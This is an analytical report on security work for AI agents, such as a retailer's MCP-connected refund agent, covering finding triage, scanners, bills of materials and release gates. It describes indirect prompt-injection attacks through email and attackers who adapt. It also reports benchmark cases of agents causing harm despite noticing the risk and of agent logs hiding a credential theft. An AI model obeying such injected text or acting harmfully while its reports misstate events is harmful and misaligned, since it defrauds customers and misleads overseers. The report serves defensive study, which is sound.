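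Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, goes further and argues that the revision moves enforcement from the protocol to "your endpoints and developers". Most of that enforcement would fall to people who connect agents to company systems, as Kale has done for two years. Even improvements to the protocol create work for them. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, warns that older servers may not have kept up, so somebody at the retailer has to know which version of the rules each server follows.

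Vendors would pass work downstream even without a written division of duties, and a document at least shows customers what they are getting. But a customer who sees an unfair term can't always refuse it. CoSAI admits that its framework sets no consequences for parties that fail in their duties, and leaves those to contracts, regulation and company policy. A large bank may get a vendor to accept penalties, but the retailer probably won't, and it has no contract with the designers of an open standard.

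In the meantime, if an outsider ought to perform a duty but hasn't agreed to, one of the retailer's own staff needs to own it. For stdio, that person is the platform lead, who can ban local MCP servers or run them in a sandbox without waiting for Anthropic to change its position.

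## How findings reach developers and whether they get fixed

In four of the six rows of the retailer's duty table, one person looks for a weakness and another fixes it. Supporters of a central security team usually have this split in mind, with a few specialists running the scanners and the builders making the changes. The weaknesses get fixed only if the findings arrive somewhere the builders look and the builders act on them.

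The dispute over who should be responsible depends partly on how many of a central team's findings builders fix, which can be measured. If builders fix most of them, there is a strong case for leaving discovery to the specialists. If builders ignore the findings, the company needs builders who find their own weaknesses, or a platform that doesn't rely on builders.

### Following the missing tool list

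Suppose the refund agent's builders made it in Microsoft Foundry and keep its code on GitHub, which Microsoft also owns. The agent still has no list of allowed tools.

Defender first has to detect the agent. Microsoft lists agents made in Foundry, Copilot Studio, Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI in one inventory if the retailer has switched on the required features. Since July, the retailer has also needed to buy Agent 365. Defender also checks a Foundry agent's settings against a set of rules and reports any that fail. For a Copilot Studio agent, the inventory shows only that the agent exists. To check whether its settings are safe, an analyst has to think to run a database query, though Microsoft supplies ready-made ones.

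The rule that flags the refund agent is called "Foundry Agent's MCP tool should be configured with allowed tools list". In June, Microsoft (2026) advised customers to turn off "Allow all" on MCP connections and enable only the tools an agent needs.

As Microsoft describes it, the rule checks whether a list of allowed functions exists. A builder in a hurry could probably satisfy it by listing every function the servers offer today, including any that exports the customer list. That would block functions added later, but it would clear the finding without fixing the whole weakness.

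Microsoft publishes all of these rules, with a severity for each. Two of the rules below concern indirect prompt injection, which reaches an agent through an email or a web page.

| Rule | Severity | The refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| An agent's MCP tool should have a list of allowed tools | Medium | Fails |
| An agent at risk of indirect prompt injection should need a person's approval for MCP actions | High | Fails |
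| An agent at risk of indirect prompt injection should have stronger guardrails | High | Fails unless its guardrail checks for this attack |
| A Foundry project should connect to its data stores through Microsoft's identity service | High | Unclear, because the rule covers the project's storage account and the shared credential opens an order database |
| An agent should have operational instructions | Medium | Passes |
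| A deployed model should have content filtering | Low | Passes unless someone has switched the filters off |

Two of the agent's three known weaknesses closely match a rule in the catalogue. The third, the shared credential, is harder for a scanner to detect because none of the catalogue's AI rules compares what a credential allows with what the agent's job requires. The builders would have to make that comparison.

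### Severity and risk

Microsoft assigns severity by rule, so an agent that looks up the weather gets the same Medium severity as one that pays refunds. According to Microsoft's *What's new in Defender for Cloud features*, findings that Defender had previously left unevaluated began to receive a separate risk level in March 2026, but that level is based only on severity. Customers need an additional plan, Defender CSPM, to get a risk level that takes an agent's surroundings into account.

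For flaws in running programs, Microsoft uses four risk factors:

- the program is reachable from the public internet
- it handles sensitive data
- someone has marked it as critical to the business
- an attacker could move through it to reach other systems

The refund agent clearly handles sensitive data. It might not count as reachable from the internet because it collects its messages from a mailbox, even though any stranger can write to that mailbox. It counts as critical only if somebody has marked it as critical. An attacker could use the case notes to move from it to the warehouse's delivery agent, but a map of network connections might not show that path. These factors suit ordinary programs, and a security lead who relied on them alone could rank the refund agent too low.

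### From the portal to the builders

The finding appears in the Defender portal, where security analysts work. Microsoft also shows Defender's recommendations in Foundry, where builders work, on the "Security posture" tab in the "Compliance" section of the "Operate" area. The tab lists each affected resource with its risk level if someone with the right role has turned on Defender for that part of the company's cloud account.

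Builders can't fix the weakness in the tab itself and have to follow a link to the Azure portal. For violations of its own guardrail policies, Foundry provides a "Fix now" button that opens the relevant setting. But builders busy with a new feature have little reason to open a compliance tab, so a finding that appears only there could go unfixed for months.

They are much more likely to see a GitHub issue, which is a task in the same list as their bug reports. To create one in the right place, Defender needs to know which code produced the running program. Microsoft calls this code-to-runtime mapping. Defender starts from the running container, identifies the image (the packaged program) that someone launched it from, and then finds the repository, or code store, where the image originated. Microsoft's *Deploy GitHub Advanced Security integration* describes the next steps:

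1. A security analyst opens the finding in Defender and looks at the diagram that links the container to its repository.
2. If nobody has raised the problem yet, the analyst chooses "Generate GitHub issue".
3. The issue appears in the repository with the list of known flaws and details of where the program runs.
4. An engineering manager assigns it to a developer, who can pass it to GitHub's Copilot coding agent.
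5. The developer reviews the proposed fix and applies it.
6. Defender marks the issue as closed.

Defender also shows changes to the issue's status or assignee, so the security lead can see who has the task without asking. If the analyst finds that GitHub already has an open alert for the same flaw, the builders already know about it and nobody has fixed it, so the analyst can ask why instead of reporting it again.

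Microsoft documents this route for flaws in containers, such as an outdated copy of a web server. A missing tool list is a problem with an agent's settings, and the retailer may not have built a container for that agent. The security lead should therefore be prepared to write the issue by hand. This takes five minutes per finding, and someone has to remember to update the finding in Defender afterwards.

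### The proposed fix and the recheck

GitHub's *Agentic autofix for code scanning alerts in public preview* (2026) announced a faster way to fix flaws that a scanner finds in code. When a developer assigns an alert to Copilot, it reads the relevant files, writes a fix and reruns the original analysis, trying again if the alert is still there. It then opens a draft pull request, a proposed change that a person has to approve. Writing a fix typically takes two to four minutes.

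A coding agent could do something similar for the refund agent by looking at which functions it normally calls and proposing a list of allowed functions. Rerunning the rule would confirm that the agent now has a list, but not that the list is right. Suppose the list leaves out a function that splits a refund between two cards, which the agent uses only a few times a month. The finding would close, but customers who need a split refund wouldn't get their money. The security tester, who does the checking in the retailer's table, therefore needs to try a forbidden function and then several kinds of ordinary refund.

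Dynatrace, which sells software for monitoring programs, divides the work differently. Its workflow also starts from what is running and ends with a developer reviewing each fix, but it assigns GitHub issues directly to Copilot, even for flaws it couldn't confirm. Copilot fixes the confirmed flaws and dismisses the rest, so a developer may never see a real flaw that Copilot dismissed by mistake.

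Anthropic's *Claude Security* starts from the code instead. For each flaw it has validated, Claude writes a patch on a separate copy of the code, and the customer decides whether to use it. The product can also send new findings automatically to the tools a team already uses, so builders don't have to check another dashboard. SecurityWeek reports that each finding comes with confidence and severity ratings, which should help builders decide what to read first.

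All three vendors keep a person in charge of accepting the fix. Their routes also all assume that there is code to fix.

### Where a finding gets stuck

A customer-service manager who built the refund agent by choosing options from menus has no repository where an issue can be filed and no code for a coding agent to edit. Someone would have to email the manager to explain the problem.

Even when an agent has a repository, it may not identify the right person. GitHub can assign an issue to the code owners, the people listed in a repository file as responsible for that code. But they may have written the refund agent's harness two years ago and since moved to another department. The agent's sponsor might be better to ask, but only if someone deliberately chose the person in the sponsor field.

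Permissions can keep findings from both builders and analysts. Viewing findings in Defender requires the Security Admin role, which few builders have, while an analyst needs access to the repository to read an alert on GitHub. An analyst without the right permissions may not see the option to create an issue, in which case Microsoft advises contacting the administrator. Limiting access makes sense because a list of unfixed weaknesses would help an attacker, and in June Microsoft (2026) presented the restriction as part of responsible disclosure. But builders need to see at least the findings about their own agent, in a form that tells them what to change.

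Sometimes builders understand a finding but have a good reason not to apply the fix. In one of its rules, for example, Microsoft recommends disabling access to its AI services by key, a kind of password. It warns in the rule's description that this will stop Azure OpenAI Studio, a tool for development and testing, from working.

The rule on human approval could cause similar trouble. If the refund agent handles 200 emails a day and makes four tool calls for each, a clerk who has to approve every call will click 800 times a day and soon stop reading, as most of Anthropic's paid testers apparently did. Requiring approval only for refunds over $200 makes more sense, but the builders have to work that out themselves because the finding contains only the general advice.

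The number of findings is also a problem. In March 2026 Microsoft began splitting grouped findings in the Azure portal into individual ones, and warned customers to expect longer lists. The change lets Defender rank each problem separately, but if 50 agents each fail four rules, the list has 200 entries. Customers can also now grant exemptions in bulk, which shortens the list without fixing anything. Granting an exemption means accepting a risk, and the head of a department such as customer service may not know that someone has done so on the department's behalf.

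Facebook's *Fix Fast* (2021) reports that an engineer there could easily have hundreds of tasks waiting, so a very important warning might get lost among trivial ones, and engineers could spend hours on a problem that turned out not to exist.

Vendors now try to shorten the list of findings before developers see it. GitHub's *Code-to-cloud risk visibility with Microsoft Defender for Cloud is now generally available* (2026) describes filters that pick out flaws in code that is running or handles sensitive data. The security team can publish the selected flaws as a campaign, a batch of work with a progress bar. Microsoft says such an alert would previously "age in a dashboard" because developers didn't know it was the critical one.

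### Facebook's nightly list

The best-known evidence on where to send findings comes from Facebook. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (2019) describes Infer, a tool that looks for bugs in a program's code without running it. At first, Infer examined all of Facebook's Android code every night. Infer's developers reviewed the results by hand and assigned 20 to 30 issues to the engineers who seemed best able to fix them. The engineers fixed almost none of these issues, even though Infer's developers believed fewer than 20% were false alarms.

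Facebook then had Infer comment on each code change while other engineers were reviewing it. The fix rate rose to over 70%, even though the analysis and its rate of false alarms stayed the same.

*Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* gives two explanations, both from engineers, for why reporting problems during code review works better than listing them nightly. An engineer who gets a report about old code has to put aside one problem and remember another, whereas during a review the code is fresh in mind. A comment on a change also usually reaches the person who caused the problem. With the nightly list, Infer's developers had to guess who that was, and sometimes the person had left the company.

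I don't think this famous comparison is entirely clean. Twenty or thirty issues is a very small number. The bugs also differed, because the nightly run covered all existing code, while the comments normally covered only bugs introduced by the latest change. An engineer could reasonably think that a bug nobody had noticed in three years could wait. Still, the difference in bugs probably doesn't explain the whole jump from almost nothing to 70%.

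Facebook handled security flaws differently. Its security tool, Zoncolan, sends a problem in a new change to the security engineer on call, who comments on the change if necessary. Security specialists can also search all of the tool's findings and create a task for the product team when a problem is important enough. Facebook detected 43.3% of its severe security bugs with Zoncolan, more than through manual reviews or reports from outsiders.

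Over 80% of Zoncolan's reports led to action, but action includes creating a task for a product team, so the share that developers fixed may be lower. The arrangement is close to what supporters of a central team want. Specialists read the reports first and deal with the false alarms, so fewer reports reach developers.

### Google's developers and false alarms

At Google, however, showing findings during code review didn't work the first time. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) describes three attempts to get developers to use the bug-finding tool FindBugs.

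In 2006 Google ran the bug-finding tool FindBugs every night and put the results on a dashboard. Few developers looked at it. A small team then began reading the results and filing bug reports for the important ones. In May 2009 hundreds of engineers spent a week on the warnings and reviewed 3,954 of them. They filed bug reports for 1,746 but fixed only 640, or 16% of those reviewed. Many of the bugs were real but not worth the effort of fixing.

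Google's third attempt showed the warnings during code review, as Facebook later did. Google dropped it in 2011, partly because too many warnings were useless and developers had stopped trusting the tool.

Google eventually set a rule that a check may appear in code review only if fewer than 10% of its warnings are "effective false positives", meaning that the developer saw the warning and did nothing useful about it. A warning about a real flaw therefore counts as an effective false positive if the developer can't understand it. Sadowski chose 10% somewhat arbitrarily, but Sadowski and colleagues found that it suited developers and matched limits at other companies.

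Google applies a stricter standard to checks that stop a program from compiling. These checks should never block correct code. Developers ignored compiler warnings, so Google fixed every existing case in its code and then turned the warnings into errors. A platform team could do the same with tool lists by fixing the existing agents and then refusing to connect any new agent that lacks a list.

The definition of an effective false positive is useful for agents. The warning "MCP tool is configured without allowed tools list" is accurate, but it may mean nothing to someone who has built only one agent. The builder would probably find it more useful to read that the refund agent can currently call 14 functions, that it has used three of them in the past month, and that one of the others exports every customer's address.

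Both studies concern professional developers and ordinary code, and an agent's weaknesses don't always appear while someone is editing it. When the builders first connect an MCP server, an automated check can comment right away, as Infer did. But if a vendor adds a function to that server six months later, no review is under way, so the finding interrupts the builders, as Facebook's nightly list did its engineers.

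### Whether developers accept fixes from AI

A finding that arrives with a ready-made fix should take builders less time to handle. Google has some encouraging evidence from before the current AI tools. When it wanted to ban a particular mistake, it automatically generated fixes across all its code, tested them and sent each team the ones for its own projects. The teams eventually approved all of them. In a survey of developers who had received such a fix, 57% were happy to get it, 41% were neutral and 2% objected, some calling it busywork. But these were simple corrections of well-understood mistakes, and swapping two words is much easier to approve than changing an agent's permissions.

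Vendors' claims for AI-written fixes are more ambitious and less informative. Algedik (2025), in *Microsoft Defender for Cloud Innovations at Ignite 2025*, promised that Microsoft's integration with GitHub would shorten repairs "from days to hours", but gave no measurement. GitHub's figure of two to four minutes is more precise, but it is the time Copilot takes to write a fix. GitHub doesn't report in its announcement how many of the fixes developers accept or how many they later have to undo.

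The retailer could collect these numbers itself by recording whether the builders accepted each proposed fix unchanged, edited it first or rejected it, and whether the weakness came back within three months. An acceptance rate alone could mislead, because tired reviewers can accept bad fixes as easily as good ones.

### Anthropic's ledger

There is better evidence on how quickly people repair the flaws that AI finds. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which uses its models to look for vulnerabilities in important software. It reports some of them to the maintainers of open-source projects, many of whom are volunteers. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count, which stood as follows on 2 November:

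| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, counted fewer fixes than Anthropic did. He went through Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings and found 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). By his count, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the findings Anthropic had reported to them, compared with about 12% by Anthropic's count.

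Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared two counts of fixed flaws, 217 and 629, and found both on Anthropic's own pages. The 217 are entries marked "fixed" in the ledger. The 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report. The 629 seems the better estimate of how many flaws have been fixed. Dividing either number by all 37,966 candidates, as critics sometimes do, also seems unfair, because maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has told them about.

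Anthropic has reported flaws faster than maintainers have patched them. By 22 May, it had reported 1,596 flaws and maintainers had patched 97, according to figures quoted by Coopersmith (2026) in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. By November, the share patched had doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of reported flaws still waiting for a patch had nearly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458.

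Some of those reports were probably only weeks old in November, and patches take time, so the final share will be higher. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) shows that 4,613 entries became public in the ledger after 8 September. In the same period the ledger gained only 15 fixes, along with 1,668 duplicates, which are repeat reports of bugs Claude had already found. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and has persistently criticized the project, but it took these figures from Anthropic's ledger.

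Anthropic agrees that the cause is the limited human capacity to check findings, report them, and design and install patches. Better scanning adds to the work waiting at each of those stages.

### When the checking moves to the recipient

Anthropic has eased its own part of the bottleneck by leaving more of the checking to maintainers. It sent them 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an outside firm's review, and it warns that these may include false alarms. Some maintainers had asked for unchecked findings.

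Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports. According to Poireault, he had analysed 34 by early November. Nineteen weren't vulnerabilities, and six were real but low severity. The other nine were still awaiting assessment, according to VulnCheck. So at least three-quarters of the reports with a verdict were false alarms, compared with Google's limit of 10%. Since late October, the curl project has accepted low- and medium-severity reports only as public issues, because of what it calls an "avalanche" of reports from all sources.

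That is one project, and the outside firms had very different results, confirming 94.2% of the findings they reviewed. But that rate includes duplicates and real bugs that the maintainer won't fix, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). Developers at Google would have counted such a report as an effective false positive if they took no action on it, even if it was technically correct.

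Inflated severity ratings make the problem worse, because they don't help anyone decide where to start when almost every finding is rated urgent. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings as critical or high, while maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings.

Cornelißen also runs a much smaller AI-assisted search for flaws, and reports that maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings in 15 projects. Before sending each finding, someone rechecks it and attaches evidence the maintainer can follow. Cornelißen is advertising a service, and the projects may have been unusually responsive or the flaws unusually easy to fix. Still, the result fits Google's and Facebook's experience that developers respond much better to a few reports they can trust.

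A company like the retailer has some advantages over Anthropic because it pays its builders, can set deadlines for repairs, and can look up who owns an agent. But its security team could easily create the same backlog. If a new scanner produces 400 findings across 50 agents and the builders can repair ten a week, the work will take 40 weeks, even if the scanner finds nothing new. The team would do better to check the findings first and send the builders the ten that matter most, with a demonstration of each attack. A weakness that most of the agents share, such as a missing tool list, could go to the platform lead instead.

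## DevSecOps for agents and what it catches before release

Facebook found that developers respond best to warnings about code they are still working on. DevSecOps uses automated checks to give them as many warnings as possible at that stage. Builders can do most of the security work, using tools that specialists supply, if those checks catch most of an agent's weaknesses. But if many weaknesses appear only in live use, someone has to monitor the running agents and respond at any hour, which few builders will do.

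### Securing agents, using agents and checking AI-written code

People use "AI DevSecOps" for several different jobs, and often cite evidence about one to support claims about another. Here it means securing an application that contains an agent, such as the refund agent.

Companies also use language models to do security work on ordinary software. *LLMs in DevSecOps* (2026), a research survey, found that studies concentrated on detecting and repairing flaws in code. It found little research on deployment or on managing passwords and keys, and limited evidence from industry.

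Checking AI-written code is a separate job from checking how an agent behaves. *When Talk Isn't Code* (2026) reports that AI-written programs passed their public tests but attackers could still exploit them. *The Agentic SDLC* (Anderson, 2026), an essay published by the insurer GEICO, cites a study in which 61% of AI-generated code worked but only 10.5% was secure. The retailer can't tell from these findings whether its refund agent will obey hidden text in an email, because a harness with flawless code can still connect a payment tool to a model that follows a stranger's instructions.

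The jobs overlap when a coding assistant writes the harness, and the retailer then needs the usual code scanners as well as everything below.

### Threat modelling

Threat modelling means working out what an attacker might want from a system and how they could get it, preferably before anyone builds it. In ordinary software, data moves along routes that programmers wrote, so a threat model can follow those routes. An agent's model chooses which tools to use at run time, so anything the agent reads could influence any tool call it makes. If the refund agent reads emails, order records and its own memory, and has five tools, the builders have 15 combinations of source and tool to consider. The worst combine text that a stranger can write with a tool that makes payments or sends messages.

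Builders usually do this with a security specialist. The builders know the tools but may need the specialist to point out that customers can also write to the order records through the delivery instructions box.

Software can map much of how untrusted text reaches an agent's powerful tools. *AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that traces these routes by reading the agent's source code. The researchers ran it on 5,399 real agent programs and found risky routes in 238 of them, or 4.4%. In 129 of those programs, a route ended in a tool that sends something to the outside world. Two of the researchers checked 100 of the reports by hand and confirmed 73. Nearly all the others were real routes to a tool that was less dangerous than AgentFlow had rated it, such as a calculator.

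The risks AgentFlow misses are more worrying. The researchers also checked 100 agents that had powerful tools but that AgentFlow hadn't flagged, and found that nine had a risk. AgentFlow typically takes 14 seconds, so builders could run it after every change. But it reads only Python programs written with five common frameworks, so it can't check an agent that a customer-service manager assembled from menus.

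### A bill of materials for agents

A bill of materials lists everything that goes into a product. Many companies already keep one for their software so they can look up which programs use a package when someone finds a flaw in it. For the refund agent, a list of packages might include a payment library, but it wouldn't show that the agent can pay out $4,000 without approval.

*AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) proposes a list that also covers the model, a fingerprint of each prompt, and every tool with its permissions. It records what the agent remembers, which actions need approval, and what the agent logs. Such a list should include more than an MCP server's name and version number. The server also gives the agent plain-language tool descriptions, which affect what the agent does (*MCP Pitfall Lab*, 2026).

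Dutta and Moharir tried their format on 13 open-source agents. It showed every category of risk that applied to them, while an ordinary software list showed 10.5% and a list designed for AI models showed 20.9%. This comparison is close to circular, because the researchers chose both the risks and the fields in the format. In a more useful test, they made 33 changes to the agents' lists, such as adding a tool or removing an approval step, and software that compared the old and new versions detected all 33. A pipeline could run the same comparison before each release and stop any version that had gained new powers.

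The comparison covers only what somebody has recorded, though. If a builder gives the agent a broader credential and forgets to update the list, the check will pass. It would be safer for the platform team to generate the list automatically from the code and the identity system, and have the builders add the agent's purpose.

Buyers should check what a product lists. When Wang and colleagues ran four tools on 100 projects, one produced 3,615 entries but identified no agents or agent tools. AgentFlow produced 2,295 entries and 1,008 links between them, such as which agent can use which tool. These lists have no settled format yet. In April, *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) called its own agent bill of materials a concept, not a ratified standard. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) puts its list of skills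 into CycloneDX, a format that many companies' security software can already read.

### Version control for prompts and permissions

Programmers keep code under version control, which records who changed what and lets a colleague review each change. Builders often treat an agent's instructions more casually, although a one-sentence edit can matter as much as new code. If someone in customer service changes "check the order before refunding" to "refund promptly to keep customers happy", fraudulent refunds may become easier to get even though the agent's code hasn't changed.

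Anderson wants companies to put prompts, rules files and MCP settings under version control and review every change for security. He cites an attack, documented by Pillar Security, in which hidden instructions in a coding agent's configuration file compromised the code the agent produced. Reviewing every change sounds like too much for a central team that can handle eight agents a week. The retailer could instead rerun its automated tests after any edit and send a change to a specialist only if it affects tools, permissions or approvals.

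Makers may not use version control, but their platform can provide a substitute. Microsoft says an agent in Copilot Studio can't change its own logic unless someone republishes it. Republishing gives the maker's company a point at which to run tests, even if the maker knows nothing about release pipelines.

### Scanning tools and skills

Builders can download ready-made tools and skills, so the next stage is to scan them for malicious content. The platform team usually runs the scanner and faces a difficult trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms.

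*The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) tested several scanners on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills. Cisco's scanner performed best, catching 73 of the malicious skills but also flagging 33 of the harmless ones. Adding a language model to it made both results worse. Suppose the retailer's builders want to install 1,000 skills, and one in 100 is malicious. The scanner would catch about nine of the ten malicious skills but also flag about 545 harmless ones, so someone would have to check about 60 flagged skills to find each malicious one. Google's developers stopped trusting tools that were far more accurate than this.

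Using several scanners doesn't solve the problem, because they often disagree. *Context Matters* (2026) compared five scanners on 27,111 skills, and only 33 were flagged by all five. *After the Party* (2026) looked at the public registry for the OpenClaw assistant, where three scanners disagreed about 23,702 of 61,990 skills. Two experienced annotators then judged a sample without seeing the scanners' results. The best scanner had flagged 61% of the skills the annotators thought needed human review, and the worst had flagged 22%. Of the skills no scanner had flagged, the annotators thought about 24% needed review.

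A skill that needs review isn't necessarily malicious, and the sample came from a pool of only 276 skills. But the retailer shouldn't treat a clean scan as approval. With scanners this unreliable, a short list of skills that somebody has read and approved looks better than letting builders install anything that passes.

### Attack tests that can block a release

Before release, testers attack the agent. An automatic check in the pipeline, called a release gate, blocks the new version if too many attacks succeed. The central security team usually supplies the attacks, and the builders supply examples of normal work and fix any failures.

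Ordinary software tests nearly always give the same result each time, so a single failure means there is a bug. An agent, however, can pass a test and fail it a minute later. *V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which a user told a coding agent to make customers' support files downloadable without a login. In one run, the model noted that this would expose private data, considered pausing and then published the files anyway. In another run with the same model and harness, it stopped. Testers therefore have to repeat each attack and count how often it works.

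They also have to check what the agent did, because its own account may be wrong. Feng and colleagues give the example of a software package that steals credentials during installation. The agent's log shows only a successful installation, but the theft appears in the records of the server that receives the credentials. For the refund agent, the test should check whether any money moved.

They also paired each of their 212 risky tasks with a harmless version of the same work, an idea worth copying. Without such pairs, an agent that refused every refund would get a perfect security score.

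Testers should attack the assembled agent, because results for the model alone can be badly misleading. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) used an automated attack that keeps rewording a harmful request. The attack succeeded on 2% of requests to GPT-5.5 alone, but on 38% to 60% when the same model ran inside an agent harness. With the newer GPT-6 Luna, the rate rose from 2% to between 8% and 30%. The harmful requests came from a user, not from instructions hidden in an email, but the retailer would still be unwise to assume that a vendor's figures for a model apply to its own agent.

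### A release gate in use

Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, gives one of the few first-hand accounts of such a gate that includes results. The system was a set of cooperating agents for marketing analysis, which a company was developing for internal use. Whenever developers merged a change, the pipeline built the new version, ran it through a bank of test conversations and scored it on five measures:

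- at least 80% of tasks succeed
- at least 90% of research conversations keep their context
- 95% of responses arrive within 15 seconds
- at least 95% of safety tests pass, including prompt injections
- at least 80% of answers that need sources cite them

The gate promoted versions that met every target, rejected those that fell below 70% of any target, and held the rest for an engineer to examine. Over four weeks and more than 20 internal releases, the company ran the tests 38 times, and the gate rejected two versions.

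The gate blocked both versions because their answers lacked sources, not because of a security weakness. Maiorano found that without the sourcing measure, the gate would have promoted them. The study is therefore good evidence that a company can run a gate like this on a fast-changing agent, but weak evidence that the gate keeps attackers out.

The safety target is also too lenient for an agent that handles money. A version could fail one safety test in 20 and still meet it. If one malicious email in 20 works, a thief who sends 100 of them is almost certain to get a refund.

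### What a clean result proves

Suppose the retailer is stricter and blocks any release if even one attack succeeds. Its testers send 300 malicious emails, none works, and the new version goes out. How safe is it?

If each attack has the same chance *p* of succeeding, regardless of how the others turn out, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. If *p* were 1%, that would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, and a higher *p* would make a clean result even less likely. The testers can therefore be 95% confident that *p* is no more than about 1%. Statisticians estimate this limit with the rule of three, which divides three by the number of clean tests.

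An attacker can try more than once, so an upper bound of 1% per attempt can still allow a high overall chance of success. If each of 100 independent attempts has a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The table shows the same calculation for other numbers of tests.

| Tests with no successful attack | 95% upper bound per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, at that bound |
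|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | Almost 100% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

These are the highest rates that fit the results reasonably well, and the true rate may be much lower, or even zero. The median run in Feng and colleagues' study took about three minutes, so the retailer could do 3,000 runs in roughly 150 hours of computer time, spread over many machines. A typical test suite of a few dozen attacks, however, is very weak evidence of what happens when someone sends the agent hundreds of emails.

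### Why real attackers break the assumptions

The calculation assumes that each attempt is drawn independently from the same pool of attacks. Testers can violate that assumption without noticing. If their 300 emails are ten attacks sent 30 times each, they have learned a lot about those ten attacks but little about any others. Counting the emails as ten tests would give an upper bound of 26%.

Attempts against a real model aren't independent either. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan in which single strong attacks on that model, now an old one, worked 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one would succeed 38% of the time in ten attempts and 99% of the time in 100. The actual figures were 33.6% and 63%, probably because the model nearly always resists in some situations and soon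 gives way in others. A company can't tell from the average which kind of situation its agent is in.

Attackers also learn, which is the more serious problem. A thief whose email fails can reword it and reuse any wording that works. *AgentCanary* (2026) compared a fixed set of attacks with attacks that software refined using the agent's responses, and concluded that doing well against the fixed set does not fully show how secure an agent is against an attacker who adapts.

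The largest test with human attackers had similar results. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. An attack succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and its final reply showed no sign of it. The attackers succeeded 8,648 times and beat every model, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. Successes rose roughly in line with attempts, so the attackers weren't running out of ideas. Some strategies also worked across several families of models and on about half of the 41 scenarios.

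The competitors had an easier job than most criminals because they could see the conversation they were attacking and knew which action they had to trigger, while the retailer's thief would have to guess both. Even so, their attacks succeeded only 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model. Gray Swan's benchmark put the same model's rate at 4.7%. This difference mostly reflects who chose the attacks. The retailer's clean result in 300 tests likewise applies only to the attacks its own testers thought of.

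A gate is still worth having because it will stop a version that has become much worse than the last one, and it makes an attacker work harder. But passing it can't justify removing the limit on refunds.

### Deployment, logs and new tests

When the agent goes live, the platform team gives it an identity and the security team checks its permissions. The new task for agents is to compare their actual access with the access listed in the bill of materials. Anderson describes a sensible check on well-run internal platforms, where an automatic probe must try to connect to an agent without logging in before the agent can enter the company's registry. The essay also warns that platforms often let all the agents in a deployment contact one another automatically, and that they establish an agent's identity at creation without verifying it again at each call. An attacker who hijacks one agent may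 then be able to reach the rest.

Once the agent is running, its action log should let an investigator reconstruct what it read, which tools it called and who approved each step. Many agents fall well short. Dutta and Moharir scored their 13 open-source agents out of 100 on whether someone could reconstruct an incident. Coding agents did best, averaging 34.6, while agents that mainly look up documents averaged 21. The platform team can collect logs for every agent, including network records that a hijacked agent can't influence. Security staff then have to read the logs, and they will need the builders' description of normal behaviour to notice anything odd.

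The last stage turns incidents into tests. At Maiorano's company, the test set grew from 59 to 133 conversations as the team added cases from failed versions and problems in everyday internal use. Builders can easily adjust the prompt until it blocks the exact email that caused the last incident, but it may not block similar emails, so the security tester should keep some variations secret.

Some incidents fall outside any single team's tests. A proper test for the theft through the warehouse would send a malicious email to the refund agent and check whether the delivery agent leaks addresses. Neither team would run that test in its own pipeline, because each tests only its own agent. The platform team would have to maintain copies of both agents for such tests, and the central team would have to decide which combinations to try.

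### Retesting when the code hasn't changed

A conventional pipeline runs only when somebody changes the code, but the retailer rents its model and connects to tools that other companies run.

Feng and colleagues found that how often an agent causes harm can depend heavily on the model. They tested 11 models in five harnesses and counted a task as compromised if the agent caused harm in any of four runs. In OpenAI's Codex harness, Qwen3.8-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol each completed 97.2% of the harmless versions of the tasks every time. But the agent caused harm on 24.3% of the risky tasks with Qwen and on 63.6% with GPT. A builder who switched models and checked only that refunds still worked would miss a difference like this.

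The harness also affects how often an agent causes harm. GLM-5.3 caused harm on 28.4% of tasks in a minimal harness and 77.0% in Codex. Feng and colleagues suggest that Codex's instructions may be part of the reason. They include "keep going until the query is completely resolved", which some models treated as a reason not to stop and ask. The agents ran without approval steps or the harnesses' built-in protections, so the rates would probably be lower under stricter settings. In tests for the *INFUSE* benchmark, researchers also replayed successful attacks in a second harness and found that the safest model in one harness may not be the safest in another.

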